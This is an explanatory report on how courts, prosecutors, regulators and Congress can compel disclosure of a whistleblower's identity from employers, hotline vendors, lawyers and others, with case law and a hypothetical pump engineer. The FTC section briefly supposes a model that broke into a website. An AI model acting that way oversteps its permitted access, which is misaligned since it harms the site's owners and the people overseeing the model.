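# Legal compulsion to reveal whistleblower identities: subpoenas, discovery and statutory exceptions

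## How a reporter's name can be demanded by law

A whistleblower is someone, usually an employee, who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to a manager, company hotline, regulator, journalist or someone else who might act on it. Here, "reporter" means a whistleblower and "journalist" means anyone who works in the press. Organisations often promise to keep a reporter's name secret, but the law gives many people ways to demand it, including litigants, prosecutors and colleagues accused in the reports, and the promise alone rarely stops them.

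A reporter's name matters because retaliation is common. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, sampled 30 cases from published lists of notable whistleblowers and found that 57% to 67% of them suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal. Only four had sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Famous whistleblowers are usually publicly named, so the sample probably understates how many reporters try to stay anonymous. Their argument for anonymity doesn't depend on the sample, because an employer can't retaliate without knowing, or thinking it knows, whom to punish.

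### Confidential reports and anonymous reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows who the reporter is and undertakes to restrict who else finds out. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* describes the condition as consent, meaning nobody reveals the name unless the reporter agrees. An anonymous report does not include a name.

Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* says that people often confuse confidential reporting with anonymous reporting, and warns that a recipient usually can't ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions. Newer hotline software has changed that. NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for employers, says a secure system can let investigators exchange messages with a reporter whose identity they don't know. But the system then needs some kind of account or mailbox for the reporter, and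 accounts can leave traces.

Suppose an engineer at a pump manufacturer discovers that someone has altered the results of a pressure test. The engineer uploads the original spreadsheet through the hotline's web form and leaves the name box empty. The report is anonymous, but the hotline's server has logged the internet address of the engineer's computer, the spreadsheet file contains its author's name, and the engineer has left a mobile number so that an investigator can text. Even without those details, the report describes a test result that only three people ever saw, so the manager who altered it can draw up a list of three suspects without any help from a court.

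Identifying information means a name or any other fact that points, directly or indirectly, to the reporter. EU law defines it about as broadly, as does the *Sample Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy* (2022), a template for offices of the US House of Representatives. The template covers author details and tracked changes in documents and location data in photographs, and it treats an unusual set of facts as sensitive even with no name attached. Its script for staff to use with whistleblowers includes the warning that "there can be no guarantee of confidentiality".

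Sometimes the response to a report is enough to reveal who made it. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) describes an auditor who receives a report in confidence and soon afterwards investigates the organisation. The organisation never sees the report, but it sees the audit, and if only a few employees had the relevant information, it can guess who made the report.

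### Who has the name and who wants it

One report can leave identifying information with several holders. In the pump example, the hotline vendor (the outside company that receives reports for the employer) has the server logs and the phone number, while the employer has the text and the spreadsheet. If the engineer also went to a regulator, a journalist or a lawyer, they are holders too, as is any email or messaging platform that can connect a pseudonymous account to a person. These holders can resist a demand on different grounds, some much stronger than others, but whoever wants the name needs to get it from only one of them.

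The people who want it have different reasons and different tools:

| Who wants the name | Typical reason | Usual means |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing party in a lawsuit | To question the reporter as a witness, or to prove what a company knew and when | Discovery request to the other side; subpoena to anyone else |
| Prosecutor | To find a witness to a crime, or the source of a leak | Grand jury subpoena |
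| Regulator | To follow up the report, or to check how the company handled it | Agency subpoena or civil investigative demand |
| Legislature | To investigate a scandal or a government failure | Order or subpoena from a committee |
| Employer | To defend itself in a case that the report set off, or to trace leaked documents | Its own records; discovery and subpoenas once a lawsuit exists |
| The accused colleague | To challenge the accuser, or to sue for defamation | Discovery in a lawsuit; in Europe, also a request for personal data |

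A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears a US prosecutor's evidence in private and decides whether to bring charges. An employer can be asked for a reporter's name, as when an injured customer requests its complaint files. It can also seek the name itself when its hotline vendor or a regulator knows it and the employer does not.

### From demand to contempt

The vocabulary is mostly American, and the steps come in a fairly fixed order.

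Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can require evidence from the other and from third parties. Reagan (2012) writes in *Confidential Discovery*, a guide for judges from the research arm of the US federal courts, that each party is presumptively entitled to all the information material to the case that its opponent controls, so long as it knows how to ask. If a faulty pump injures a worker who then sues, the worker's lawyers can send the manufacturer a discovery request for every internal complaint about pressure tests, including the engineer's report.

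The hotline vendor isn't a party to the lawsuit, so the lawyers need a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced by the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *Rule 45. Subpoena*, governs subpoenas in federal civil cases. A judge doesn't have to approve a subpoena in advance. The court clerk gives the parties signed forms to fill in, and a lawyer with the right to practise in that court can also issue one. Before serving a demand for documents, the lawyer must send notice and a copy to every party in the case. A reporter is often not a party, and the rule then doesn't require anyone to tell them about the demand.

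What happens next depends on the vendor. It can comply, and then no judge ever considers whether the name should have come out. It can send a written objection, within 14 days or by the deadline for compliance if that falls sooner. An objection puts the burden back on the worker's lawyers, who must ask a court to compel production, and the vendor then owes only what the court orders. Or the vendor can file a motion to quash, a request that the court cancel or narrow the subpoena. The judge must grant it if the subpoena

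- allows too little time,
- exceeds the geographical limits,
- imposes an undue burden, or
- calls for "privileged or other protected matter" and no exception or waiver applies.

The judge also has discretion to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Neither list includes a promise of secrecy to a reporter as such.

A holder who relies on a privilege, a legal right to withhold relevant evidence from a court, must claim it openly and describe what it is withholding. The description must be detailed enough for the other side to contest the claim, but must not reveal the secret. This is difficult when the secret is a person's identity, because even a general description can narrow down who the person is. For example, if the pressure-test team has three members, "email from a member of the pressure-test team" narrows the possible senders to three.

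A protective order limits who may see disclosed material and how they may use it. Without one, a party who learns a name through discovery is presumptively free to pass it on, even to the press. To get one, a party must show good cause, which Reagan explains as a specific and serious injury that disclosure would cause; general claims of harm are not enough. The most useful version for a reporter is the "attorney eyes only" order, under which the opposing lawyer learns the name but may not tell the client. It is especially helpful to someone who fears an employer more than the employer's law firm.

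A protective order is still a weaker protection than keeping the name out of the case altogether. The court can modify the order later, and it doesn't cover what a party finds out by other means. Criminal investigators may also be able to obtain the name despite the order. In several federal circuits (the regions into which the US divides its appeal courts), including the Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh, a grand jury subpoena automatically overrides a protective order from a civil case. The Second Circuit tends to uphold the order unless the government shows something like a compelling need, or that the court should never have granted the order.

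Regulators can act before there is any lawsuit. A US agency can issue a civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena, while it is still deciding whether to bring a case. An overview by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency (FTC (2025)), explains that the agency's ordinary subpoenas and civil investigative demands can both obtain existing documents and oral testimony, but that a civil investigative demand can also require written answers to questions. An agency could therefore ask a company directly who filed a report, even if no document in the company's files contains the name.

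A company that objects to a demand files a petition to limit or quash it, and the Commission that made the demand rules first. If the company still refuses, the agency can't punish it directly and has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Some recipients can get to court sooner. In April 2026, the Supreme Court let a charity bring a free-association challenge to a state subpoena for its donors' personal details before any court had enforced the subpoena, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026).

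Contempt is the last step, and a court can use it to fine or jail a holder who disobeys its order without an adequate excuse. Under Rule 45, a court may also treat ignoring a subpoena as contempt. Few holders let matters get that far, and a company's lawyers usually decide earlier whether to contest the demand for a reporter's name.

### Promises, privileges and statutory bars

Whether the holder of a reporter's name can resist a legal demand for it depends mainly on what kind of protection the holder can invoke. A promise of secrecy, made by contract or company policy, can bar the holder from volunteering the name, and the reporter may have a claim if the holder does so anyway. But the court is not a party to that promise and can still order disclosure.

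Courts were ordering journalists to name their sources at least as early as 1914. That year a Honolulu newspaper printed a grand jury's finding before the grand jury had reported it to the court. The grand jury called the paper's city editor and asked who had leaked it. He refused to answer, saying that he had received the information in confidence, that keeping it was a matter of honour, and that a paper which broke such confidences would soon have no sources. In *In re Wayne* (1914), the federal district court in Hawaii called the journalists' custom "worthy of respect" but ruled that he had to answer or be committed for contempt. The court relied on the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who had written that "no pledge of privacy, nor oath of secrecy" could stand against a court's demand for the truth. The editor immediately named his source and produced the source to testify. The High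 Court of Australia reached the same result in 1940, when another editor refused to tell an official inquiry where his information came from.

A privilege is different because it is part of the law the court applies. The familiar ones cover communications between a client and a lawyer and between a penitent and a priest. There are few privileges, and the US Supreme Court has said, in a passage excerpted on the Harvard Wiki, that they are "not lightly created nor expansively construed". The Hawaii court held that it had no power to create new ones. Legislatures do, and Maryland's had already passed a statute protecting journalists' sources. Wigmore expected that statute to remain unique, but most US states have now passed something similar.

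How well a privilege protects a reporter depends on whether it is absolute or qualified and on who holds it. A qualified privilege lets the judge weigh the need for the evidence against the reason for secrecy. The informer's privilege, for example, is the US government's qualified right to withhold the name of a person who reported a violation of law to it. Because the privilege belongs to the government, a private employer that holds the same name can't automatically rely on it.

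A statutory bar goes further than a privilege in that it forbids the holder to disclose, rather than only allowing a refusal. Nettheim (2025), in *Private Information in Public Hands*, describes public agencies using both to resist demands from courts. They cite a statutory secrecy provision, Crown privilege (the government's own right to withhold evidence), or both. The court must then choose between the public interest in a fair trial and the public interest in secrecy.

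How well a confidentiality law protects a reporter's name depends largely on its exceptions. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards* recommends a ban on knowingly releasing a whistleblower's identity without written consent "unless disclosure is required by law". A court order is such a requirement, so the ban would stop a manager from revealing the name carelessly or putting it in a press release out of spite, but would do much less against a litigant who has persuaded a judge to order disclosure. The same standards call for timely written notice before anyone discloses the name, which at least gives the reporter a chance to hire a lawyer and object.

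### Protection from retaliation is a separate right

Most of what people call whistleblower protection is a ban on retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines it as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report wrongdoing, and treats secure or anonymous channels as a matter of how reports are submitted. Company policies can also separate anonymity from protection against retaliation. Microsoft's safety framework for advanced AI offers staff "protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

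A ban on retaliation limits what an employer may do to a reporter, but not who may learn the reporter's name. A judge who orders a company to hand over a complaint file is not retaliating, and neither is the company when it obeys. A litigant can even use the ban to argue for disclosure, on the grounds that revealing the name is less dangerous if the law already forbids the employer to punish the reporter. This may not reassure reporters who have seen how retaliation works in practice, because the remedy comes after the retaliation, and often only once they have proved the employer's motive.

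In Britain, a worker dismissed for a protected disclosure can claim automatic unfair dismissal, with no cap on compensation and without the usual minimum length of service. But according to *What is whistleblowing?* by the British law firm rradar, the employer has no legal obligation to protect the worker's confidentiality, although it is good practice to do so. To win the claim, the worker must come forward by name and show that the disclosure was the reason for the dismissal.

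## Demands on the employer and its hotline vendor in US law

In a US lawsuit, the employer is usually the easiest holder of information about a whistleblower to reach, because it is often a party to the case and has the text of the report. The hotline vendor matters most when the reporter gave no name and only the vendor's records could identify them.

### Relevance and proportionality

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The party seeking the evidence must first show that it is relevant. The other side must then give specific reasons why the request is disproportionate, as the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee explained in *Allgood v. Baptist Memorial Medical Group, Inc* (2020). Courts weigh the importance of the issues, the amount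 of money in dispute, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the evidence would help resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

An argument about danger to a third person fits better under Rule 26(c) than under those six factors, none of which addresses it. The rule lets a judge issue protective orders to shield "a party or person" from annoyance, embarrassment, oppression or undue burden. A judge can restrict who sees the evidence or, as the federal court in *Ladach v. Romulus* noted, forbid the discovery altogether.

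*Allgood* shows how one whistleblower's lawsuit can threaten the anonymity of others. Margaret Allgood reported that a doctor at her hospital group, Baptist, was overbilling Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people. Baptist suspended her for four months, and she sued for retaliation. To prove Baptist's motive, she requested anyone's past complaints about the same doctor. The judge accepted that retaliation against earlier complainants could be evidence of motive, but refused the request because it went back to the start of the doctor's employment. He ordered Baptist to produce evidence about a colleague who, according to Allgood, had complained about the doctor and then lost her job. A request limited to the two or three years before the suspension might well have succeeded, and it could have identified complainants Allgood didn't know about.

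Baptist also relied on a Tennessee statute that makes privileged the records of hospital quality committees and statements made to them. The judge held that the statute had no effect, because state privilege law doesn't apply to a claim under federal law. Many whistleblower suits are federal, so a state privilege can fail to protect the name of someone who relied on it when speaking up.

Sometimes the whistleblower's name isn't relevant. In *Langley v. International Business Machines Corp* (2019), a longtime IBM employee claimed that the company had dismissed him because of his age, and relied partly on internal planning documents that current or former colleagues had given him. IBM asked the US District Court for the Western District of Texas to make him name those colleagues. It wanted to ask them who had written the documents, whether the documents were only drafts, and whether they knew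 anything that would help IBM.

The judge refused IBM's demand. IBM had created the documents and was better placed than any leaker to trace their authors. Langley relied on the papers themselves and his 23 years at the company, not on anything the leakers had told him. The judge concluded that IBM's main aim was to stop the leak, and that "wanting to plug a leak is not a legitimate basis" for such a demand. He also ordered IBM to hand over complete originals of the documents within 20 days.

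The ruling helps reporters, but its reasoning is narrow. If Langley had relied on what his colleagues said, IBM would have had a much better argument for questioning them. The same distinction matters to the engineer who reported the altered pressure test. The injured worker's lawyers may not need to know who uploaded the spreadsheet if they can prove their case from it, but if they want to prove that the manufacturer knew the pump was dangerous, the person who warned the company is an obvious witness.

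### Data that the vendor stores for the employer

Rule 34 governs requests for documents and gives the other side thirty days to respond or object. It covers whatever is in a party's "possession, custody, or control". Most federal courts hold that a party controls any document it has the legal right to obtain from whoever is storing it, and some require only the practical ability to get it. An employer therefore can't avoid a request just by keeping its hotline reports on another company's server.

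NAVEX's *Privacy Statement* (2025) suggests that employers have considerable control over their hotline data. The company says it handles the data on behalf of the employer, which decides what to collect, how to use it and how long to keep it. NAVEX's EthicsPoint hotline may record a reporter's name, job location and department, the details of the incident, and a personal PIN for follow-up messages, and NAVEX's applications may automatically collect IP addresses for security. An employer that can direct the vendor to keep or delete such data would struggle to persuade a judge that the data is outside its control.

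But suppose the pump manufacturer's vendor has agreed never to give it the internet address behind an anonymous report. The manufacturer then has a right to the report but perhaps not to the address log, and a court that looks for a legal right of access may find that it doesn't control the log. The worker's lawyers would then need to subpoena the vendor. Such a clause is worth having because it keeps the employer from looking up the address itself, but a court could still order the vendor to produce the log.

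Besides requesting documents, lawyers can send the manufacturer written questions, called interrogatories, asking it to identify everyone who complained about the test. They can also ask a manager the same question in a deposition, which is an interview under oath before trial. A manager who has worked out that the engineer wrote the report may then have to say so.

### A subpoena to the vendor

A Rule 45 subpoena to a third party can reach as far as ordinary discovery between the parties, as the US District Court for the District of Oregon noted in *Van Wagner v. Peters*. Oregon matters because NAVEX has its headquarters there. Under Rule 45, disputes over a subpoena go to the court for the place of compliance, so a lawsuit in Texas or New York can produce a dispute over hotline data in Oregon. The Oregon court's *LR 45-1 Subpoena-Related Motions Where This Court Is Not the Issuing Court*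 (2015) lets someone who isn't a party to the original case appear in the title of the papers as "movant". The rule covers only the title, so a reporter who wanted to keep their name out of the court's public file would still have to ask the judge.

Only the vendor can suspend production just by objecting in writing. *Third-Party Witnesses* (2023), an OTLA Trial Lawyer article for Oregon litigators, notes that a party who didn't receive the subpoena has no equivalent right. That party has to go to court, which employers can sometimes do. In *Johnson v. US Bancorp* (2012), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington let a bank challenge a subpoena about one of its officers' phone calls, partly because the bank's own privacy interests might be at stake. An employer could make a similar argument about its hotline, but its interests may differ from the reporter's, particularly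 if it also wants to learn the reporter's name.

NAVEX Global's *Data Privacy Transparency Report*, dated November 2021, lists how many such demands the company received each year from 2010. The counts total 8 requests from government and 63 from private parties. The government requests came from the Department of Justice, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the US Army's criminal investigators and the City of Chicago. Private requests peaked at nine in 2016.

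These numbers are low for a company with thousands of customers, but they are a poor measure of how often hotline reports end up in court. They cover every kind of customer data, including training records, and they leave out reports that litigants obtained directly from the employer, which is the more natural route and one that NAVEX encourages. When a private party asks for data, NAVEX may challenge the request in court or tell the party to get the information from its opponent through discovery. Sending the party back to the employer keeps NAVEX out of the dispute but doesn't necessarily protect the reporter.

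NAVEX says its lawyers review every request and challenge or reject those that have no valid legal basis or are unclear or too broad. The material it discloses may include names, job titles, email addresses, phone numbers and log-in credentials. For hotline reports, it may also include the contact details of people who could provide more information and an account of how the reporter learned of the violation. That account can identify the reporter even if the vendor deletes every name and number from the file.

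### Confidentiality without a privilege

Some employers have claimed a legal privilege for what staff tell them in confidence. The aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas employed an ombudsman, a neutral official with whom staff could discuss problems confidentially. In *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1991), the ombudsman asked the US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri to keep what staff had told her out of discovery, and the court agreed. Six years later, the same ombudsman's files were at issue in another employee's lawsuit, *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas*. The trial judge recognised an ombudsman privilege, but the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Missouri and neighbouring states, reversed the decision because it found too little justification for creating one. *Federal Privilege in the Ombudsman Process*, a history of these rulings, calls *Carman* "the first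 strike" against the privilege. An employee who confided in the ombudsman because of the 1991 ruling would have been relying on a protection that the appeal court didn't recognise.

Without a privilege, a promise of confidentiality becomes one consideration among several. The results vary, even between people in much the same position.

The starkest example comes from Canada, where discovery works similarly. *Confidentiality Limited* (Lee, 2024) describes *Jarvis v. The Toronto-Dominion Bank*, an Ontario case in which the bank dismissed an employee based on anonymous complaints and a confidential investigation. The bank had promised confidentiality to the whistleblower and the other complainants, but when the employee sued for wrongful dismissal, the court ordered it to hand over the complaints unredacted. The ruling doesn't bind American judges, but they would recognize the employee's argument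 that the bank was using the complaints to justify the dismissal and that it is hard to answer an accusation without knowing who made it.

In *Ramirez v. Boehringer Ingelheim* (2005), doctors had reported misconduct by a drug company's sales representative to his employer. The First Circuit protected their identities because it was concerned that he might "seek reprisal against them if he learned their identities", according to the New York City Bar Association's *Dialogue on the Current Law and Proposals for Reform*, a paper by securities lawyers. Earlier that year, in *Gill v. Gulfstream Park*, the same court had ruled on the names of confidential sources who had reported wrongdoing to a trade association. It held that the trial judge had abused his discretion by failing to weigh the public interest and the sources' need for confidentiality. Under *Gill*, a judge in that circuit can't treat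 confidentiality as irrelevant just because no privilege applies, though the judge may still order the names disclosed.

In *Management Information Technologies, Inc. v. Alyeska Pipeline Service Co* (1993), the company that runs the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline wanted to know who had allegedly leaked its documents to the people suing it. Judge Stanley Sporkin of the US District Court for the District of Columbia changed his mind on reconsideration and refused the company's demands. The Bar paper quotes him as finding the informants' identities "at best marginally relevant" to the case, and says his opinion discusses at length the retaliation that whistleblowers face. A serious risk of retaliation is a much stronger reason to withhold a name when the name would add so little to the lawsuit.

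An employer can seek a compromise between full disclosure and refusal. In *Gordanier v. Montezuma Water Company* (2010), the employer asked a federal court in Colorado to let it redact the names of employees who had complained and to restrict the documents to attorneys' eyes only. Courts can refuse either measure. In a dispute over an internal hospital report, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered the hospital to produce the report unredacted, reasoning that a protective order would sufficiently protect an individual's privacy. In *Gillespie v. Charter Communications*, a federal court in Missouri granted the request of an employee who was suing Charter and ordered the company to produce documents without the "attorneys' eyes only" label.

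### Privilege over an internal investigation

A private employer's strongest privilege is usually attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The leading case on how it applies to companies is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, suspected that its foreign subsidiaries had bribed officials. Its lawyers sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed employees, and the US tax authority demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege covered what employees of any rank had told the lawyers at the company's direction so that it could get legal advice.

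The privilege covered what Upjohn's employees told its lawyers, but not the underlying facts. A company can keep such communications privileged and still reveal which employees made them. Upjohn had already given the tax authority a list of the employees who had communicated with its lawyers, and the authority had interviewed about 25 of them.

An employer may even reveal witnesses' names to keep an investigation report from being disclosed. The Employer Handbook's *Can sexual harassment plaintiff force you to disclose a workplace investigation report* describes a case in which an employee who was suing sought a lawyer's workplace investigation report, or at least its factual summaries. The court refused, partly because the employer had by then disclosed the names of everyone the lawyer had interviewed, so the employee could get the facts from them. This suits an employer that mainly wants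 to protect its lawyer's report, but it is much worse for a witness who spoke on the understanding that nobody outside the investigation would know.

That court was applying the work-product doctrine, which protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. The doctrine can protect a whole file. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon held that a justice department's investigation file was protected work product, and so didn't need to consider the other objections to a subpoena. But an opponent can get the factual parts of work product by showing a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere, an exception that attorney-client privilege doesn't have.

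Whether either protection covers a hotline investigation depends on why the company carried it out. The main authority is *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014). Harry Barko, a former employee, accused the military contractor KBR of defrauding the US government in Iraq, and asked for the files of an internal investigation into tips about the same conduct. The trial judge ordered KBR to produce them, reasoning that the company had investigated to comply with regulations and company policy, not to get legal advice. The federal appeal court in Washington disagreed, holding that legal advice only had to be one of the significant purposes of the investigation. The court also held that it didn't matter that non-lawyers had done most of the interviews, because they were working for the company's legal department.

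The trial judge then found other grounds for disclosure. In December 2014 he ordered KBR to release redacted parts of the investigation reports because Barko had shown a substantial need for the facts. In 2015 the appeal court intervened a second time and blocked the order. A smaller company might have settled or handed over the documents rather than go to the appeal court twice.

An employee's report to an outside hotline is harder to protect than an interview with a company lawyer. The vendor takes the call before any lawyer is involved, and the employee usually wants the problem fixed rather than legal advice about it. FindLaw, a legal publisher, lists the loss of attorney-client privilege among the long-term risks of outsourcing a hotline. A company could reduce the risk by having the vendor work for its lawyers, but the original report might still be an ordinary business record.

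Even a valid privilege may not protect the reporter, because it belongs to the company. Management can waive it without the reporter's consent, for example to show a court that it investigated a complaint properly or to win leniency from prosecutors. The technology company Cognizant investigated suspected bribery and gave prosecutors detailed accounts of its interviews with employees. The government then charged two former executives, who subpoenaed the company's records. In *United States v. Coburn* (2022), the US District Court for the District of New Jersey held that Cognizant had waived its privilege over the interviews it had described, so the executives might obtain what employees had told the company's lawyers about them in confidence.

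### Former employees as unnamed informants

Shareholders who sue a company for fraud particularly need insiders, because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires them to allege detailed facts at the outset and postpones discovery until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Their lawyers therefore interview former employees and cite them in the complaint without naming them. Courts generally allow this if the complaint describes each informant well enough to show that someone in that job would probably know the facts. That description also helps the company guess who the informant is.

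Anonymity often ends once discovery starts. *Securities Action Plaintiff Required to Identify Confidential Informants*, an advisory from the law firm Troutman, describes a November 2011 ruling against a pension fund that was suing Arbitron, a company known for measuring radio audiences. The fund's complaint relied on 11 former employees, whom it called only "Confidential Informants". The fund had also given Arbitron a list of 83 current and former officers and employees likely to have relevant information. The list included the 11 informants, but the fund wouldn't say which they were.

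The federal court in Manhattan ordered the fund to identify the informants. It noted that the complaint "prominently" cited their first-hand knowledge as support, and held that Rule 26 clearly required the fund to disclose their names unless a privilege applied. The fund argued that the names were work product because they would reveal which witnesses its lawyers considered important. The court replied that lawyers have many reasons for mentioning or leaving out a witness, so the list would reveal little about their thinking.

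The court also considered that, if it refused, Arbitron could question all 83 people under oath about whether they had made the statements in the complaint. The names would almost certainly come out after many expensive depositions. Being one of 83 people gives a source reasonable protection against guesswork, but not against an opponent who can make each of them answer. The engineer who reported the pressure test could be found the same way with only three depositions.

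The court found no "reliable, non-conclusory basis" for thinking that any of the 11 faced a risk of retaliation serious enough to justify secrecy. It gave the fund one week to produce evidence about particular informants, which is very little time to find evidence of what an employer might do to someone it hasn't yet identified.

The New York City Bar Association's paper contains the fullest argument against this kind of disclosure, but that argument isn't the association's position. A subcommittee of lawyers from both sides of securities cases wrote the paper, and because they couldn't agree, each side wrote its own half of it.

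The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that courts miss most of the harm of disclosure when they ask for proof of a threat to a particular person. Most of it, they said, comes from fear, because potential informants who expect exposure will stay silent whether or not the fear is justified. They added that laws against retaliation do little for an informant whom a prospective employer refuses to hire, and that many informants never testify, so the defence may have little use for their names. They wanted judges to weigh the harm of disclosure against the defence's need for the names, as they do when the government invokes its informer's privilege.

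The defence lawyers answered that the informer's privilege exists for people who report to the government, and that private lawsuits don't raise the same policy concerns. They questioned whether any evidence showed that unnamed informants in these cases had suffered retaliation. They also worried that they couldn't test the informants' stories, quoting a Seventh Circuit opinion on such sources: "Perhaps they are lying. Perhaps they don't even exist." They argued that almost every informant should give an early deposition if the complaint survives, and that a protective order letting only a small group learn the name would deal with any real danger.

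The plaintiffs' lawyers are probably right about the fear, and the defence lawyers have a point about fairness, since a company facing a very expensive lawsuit should be able to find out whether its accusers said what the complaint attributes to them. Most of the disagreement is about timing. Judge Shira Scheindlin, whom the defence lawyers quote, wrote that "once a litigation is pending, the balance of interests change". But informants decide whether to talk long before that, and need to know then what will happen later. They can't tell from the rulings, because some judges have treated informants' names as work product and kept them secret, while others have ordered disclosure on very similar facts.

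### A limit from labour law

Federal labor law also restricts employers when they ask the questions themselves. It protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union, and the National Labor Relations Board enforces it. In *Guess?, Inc.* (2003), a clothing company's lawyer was deposing an employee about a workplace injury claim and asked which colleagues had attended union meetings. The Board held the question unlawful.

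Under the Board's test, a question about protected activity must be relevant to the lawsuit and must not have an illegal objective. The employer's need for the answer must also outweigh the employees' interest in confidentiality. This test is more protective than Rule 26, under which a party must usually disclose relevant evidence unless someone shows a good reason to withhold it.

However, it covers only some reporters. The law excludes supervisors, and the activity must be "concerted", which roughly means employees act together or on one another's behalf. Two engineers who complain that a test rig could injure the people working on it have a good claim to protection. An engineer who reports alone that the company is deceiving its customers probably doesn't. The Board's own proceedings may also finish long after the employee has had to answer the question.

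### Grand juries

A grand jury subpoena is much harder to resist than a civil one. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a grand jury investigating the interstate trade in obscene material had demanded business records from several companies. The Supreme Court held that courts must presume a grand jury subpoena to be reasonable. If a company objects that the material is irrelevant, the judge must reject the objection unless there is "no reasonable possibility" that the category of material sought will produce information relevant to the general subject of the investigation. Prosecutors don't need to show that the evidence would be admissible at trial.

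A prosecutor investigating falsified safety tests could easily meet that standard with a demand for every hotline report about the tests. The *Langley* argument, that the company already has the documents and doesn't need the person, has no equivalent here because a large part of a grand jury's job is to find people who know things. Attorney-client privilege still applies. The reporter may never hear about the subpoena, since a court can forbid an electronic service provider to tell anyone about it, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit confirmed in 2020.

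Grand jury secrecy gives the reporter some protection afterwards. Prosecutors and jurors generally may not reveal what the grand jury hears, so the government can learn the reporter's name without the employer learning it. The secrecy won't last if the case goes to trial and the reporter is a witness.

### Congress

Congressional committees can issue subpoenas on any subject Congress could legislate on, and courts have very little power to intervene in advance. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed the bank records of an organisation that ran coffeehouses near military bases and supported anti-war newspapers. The organisation sued, arguing that the records would expose its donors. The Supreme Court held that courts couldn't block the subpoena, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative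 work.

The donors' names were in a bank's records, much as a reporter's might be in a hotline vendor's. If the vendor chooses to comply with a committee's subpoena, the reporter has little chance of stopping it. A vendor or employer that refuses is in a stronger position, because it can raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. To enforce it, Congress must ask a court to order compliance or vote to refer the refusal to prosecutors as a crime. But committees have long maintained that they don't have to respect attorney-client privilege, so even an investigation that *Upjohn* protects in court may not be safe from them.

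### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer-protection law, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that the spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands.

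Neither outlet reported that the FTC had asked who raised concerns inside the companies. The agency could still learn some of those names without asking for them. An employee's message warning that a model had broken into a website is a document about a security incident, and it normally includes the employee's name. An executive under oath might also have to explain how the company first heard of the problem.

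Disclosure to the FTC is less dangerous to a whistleblower than disclosure to an opponent in a lawsuit. The agency must generally keep what it obtains this way confidential, and the employer learns nothing new by handing over its own files. The main risk is that the name will spread further, because the FTC can't withhold the material from a congressional committee that asks for it and may use it in its own lawsuit. To prevent this, a company could ask to replace whistleblowers' names with codes. FTC rules require the recipient of a demand to discuss its objections with agency staff before petitioning to limit or quash it, and that meeting would be the natural time to ask.

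## Demands on lawyers, journalists and online platforms

Whistleblowers who don't trust the company hotline often go to a lawyer, a journalist or a website instead. All three can refuse some, but not all, of the demands that a hotline vendor would have to meet. Journalists and websites have very little protection against a grand jury subpoena.

### A lawyer's client

The engineer who found the altered pressure test would be safer confiding in a personal lawyer than in the company's, because the privilege over those conversations would belong to the engineer and the pump manufacturer couldn't waive it. But US courts generally hold that the privilege doesn't cover the client's identity. Clients don't usually hire lawyers in secret, and a judge can't tell whether a privilege exists without knowing that there is a client.

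Lawyers also owe their clients a professional duty of confidentiality, which is broader than the privilege and does cover the client's name. The duty bars a lawyer from volunteering the name, but the American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to disclose it to comply with a court order.

The main exception comes from *Baird v. Koerner* (1960). Some taxpayers had concluded that they owed the US government money. They weren't yet under investigation, and their advisers wanted them to be in a better position if that changed. A tax lawyer named Baird sent the tax authority a cashier's cheque for about $12,700, with a letter that didn't identify the taxpayers. The authority demanded their names, Baird refused, and a trial judge held him in contempt. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, reversed the decision because the letter had already revealed why the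 clients had gone to a lawyer. Naming them would therefore have revealed which taxpayers believed they had underpaid, which they had said in confidence.

Some courts then read *Baird* as protecting any client whose name would be incriminating. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reading in *In re Osterhoudt* (1983). A name is privileged only if revealing it would also reveal a confidential communication, regardless of the trouble it might cause the client. A whistleblower's fear of dismissal therefore does not make their name privileged under this exception.

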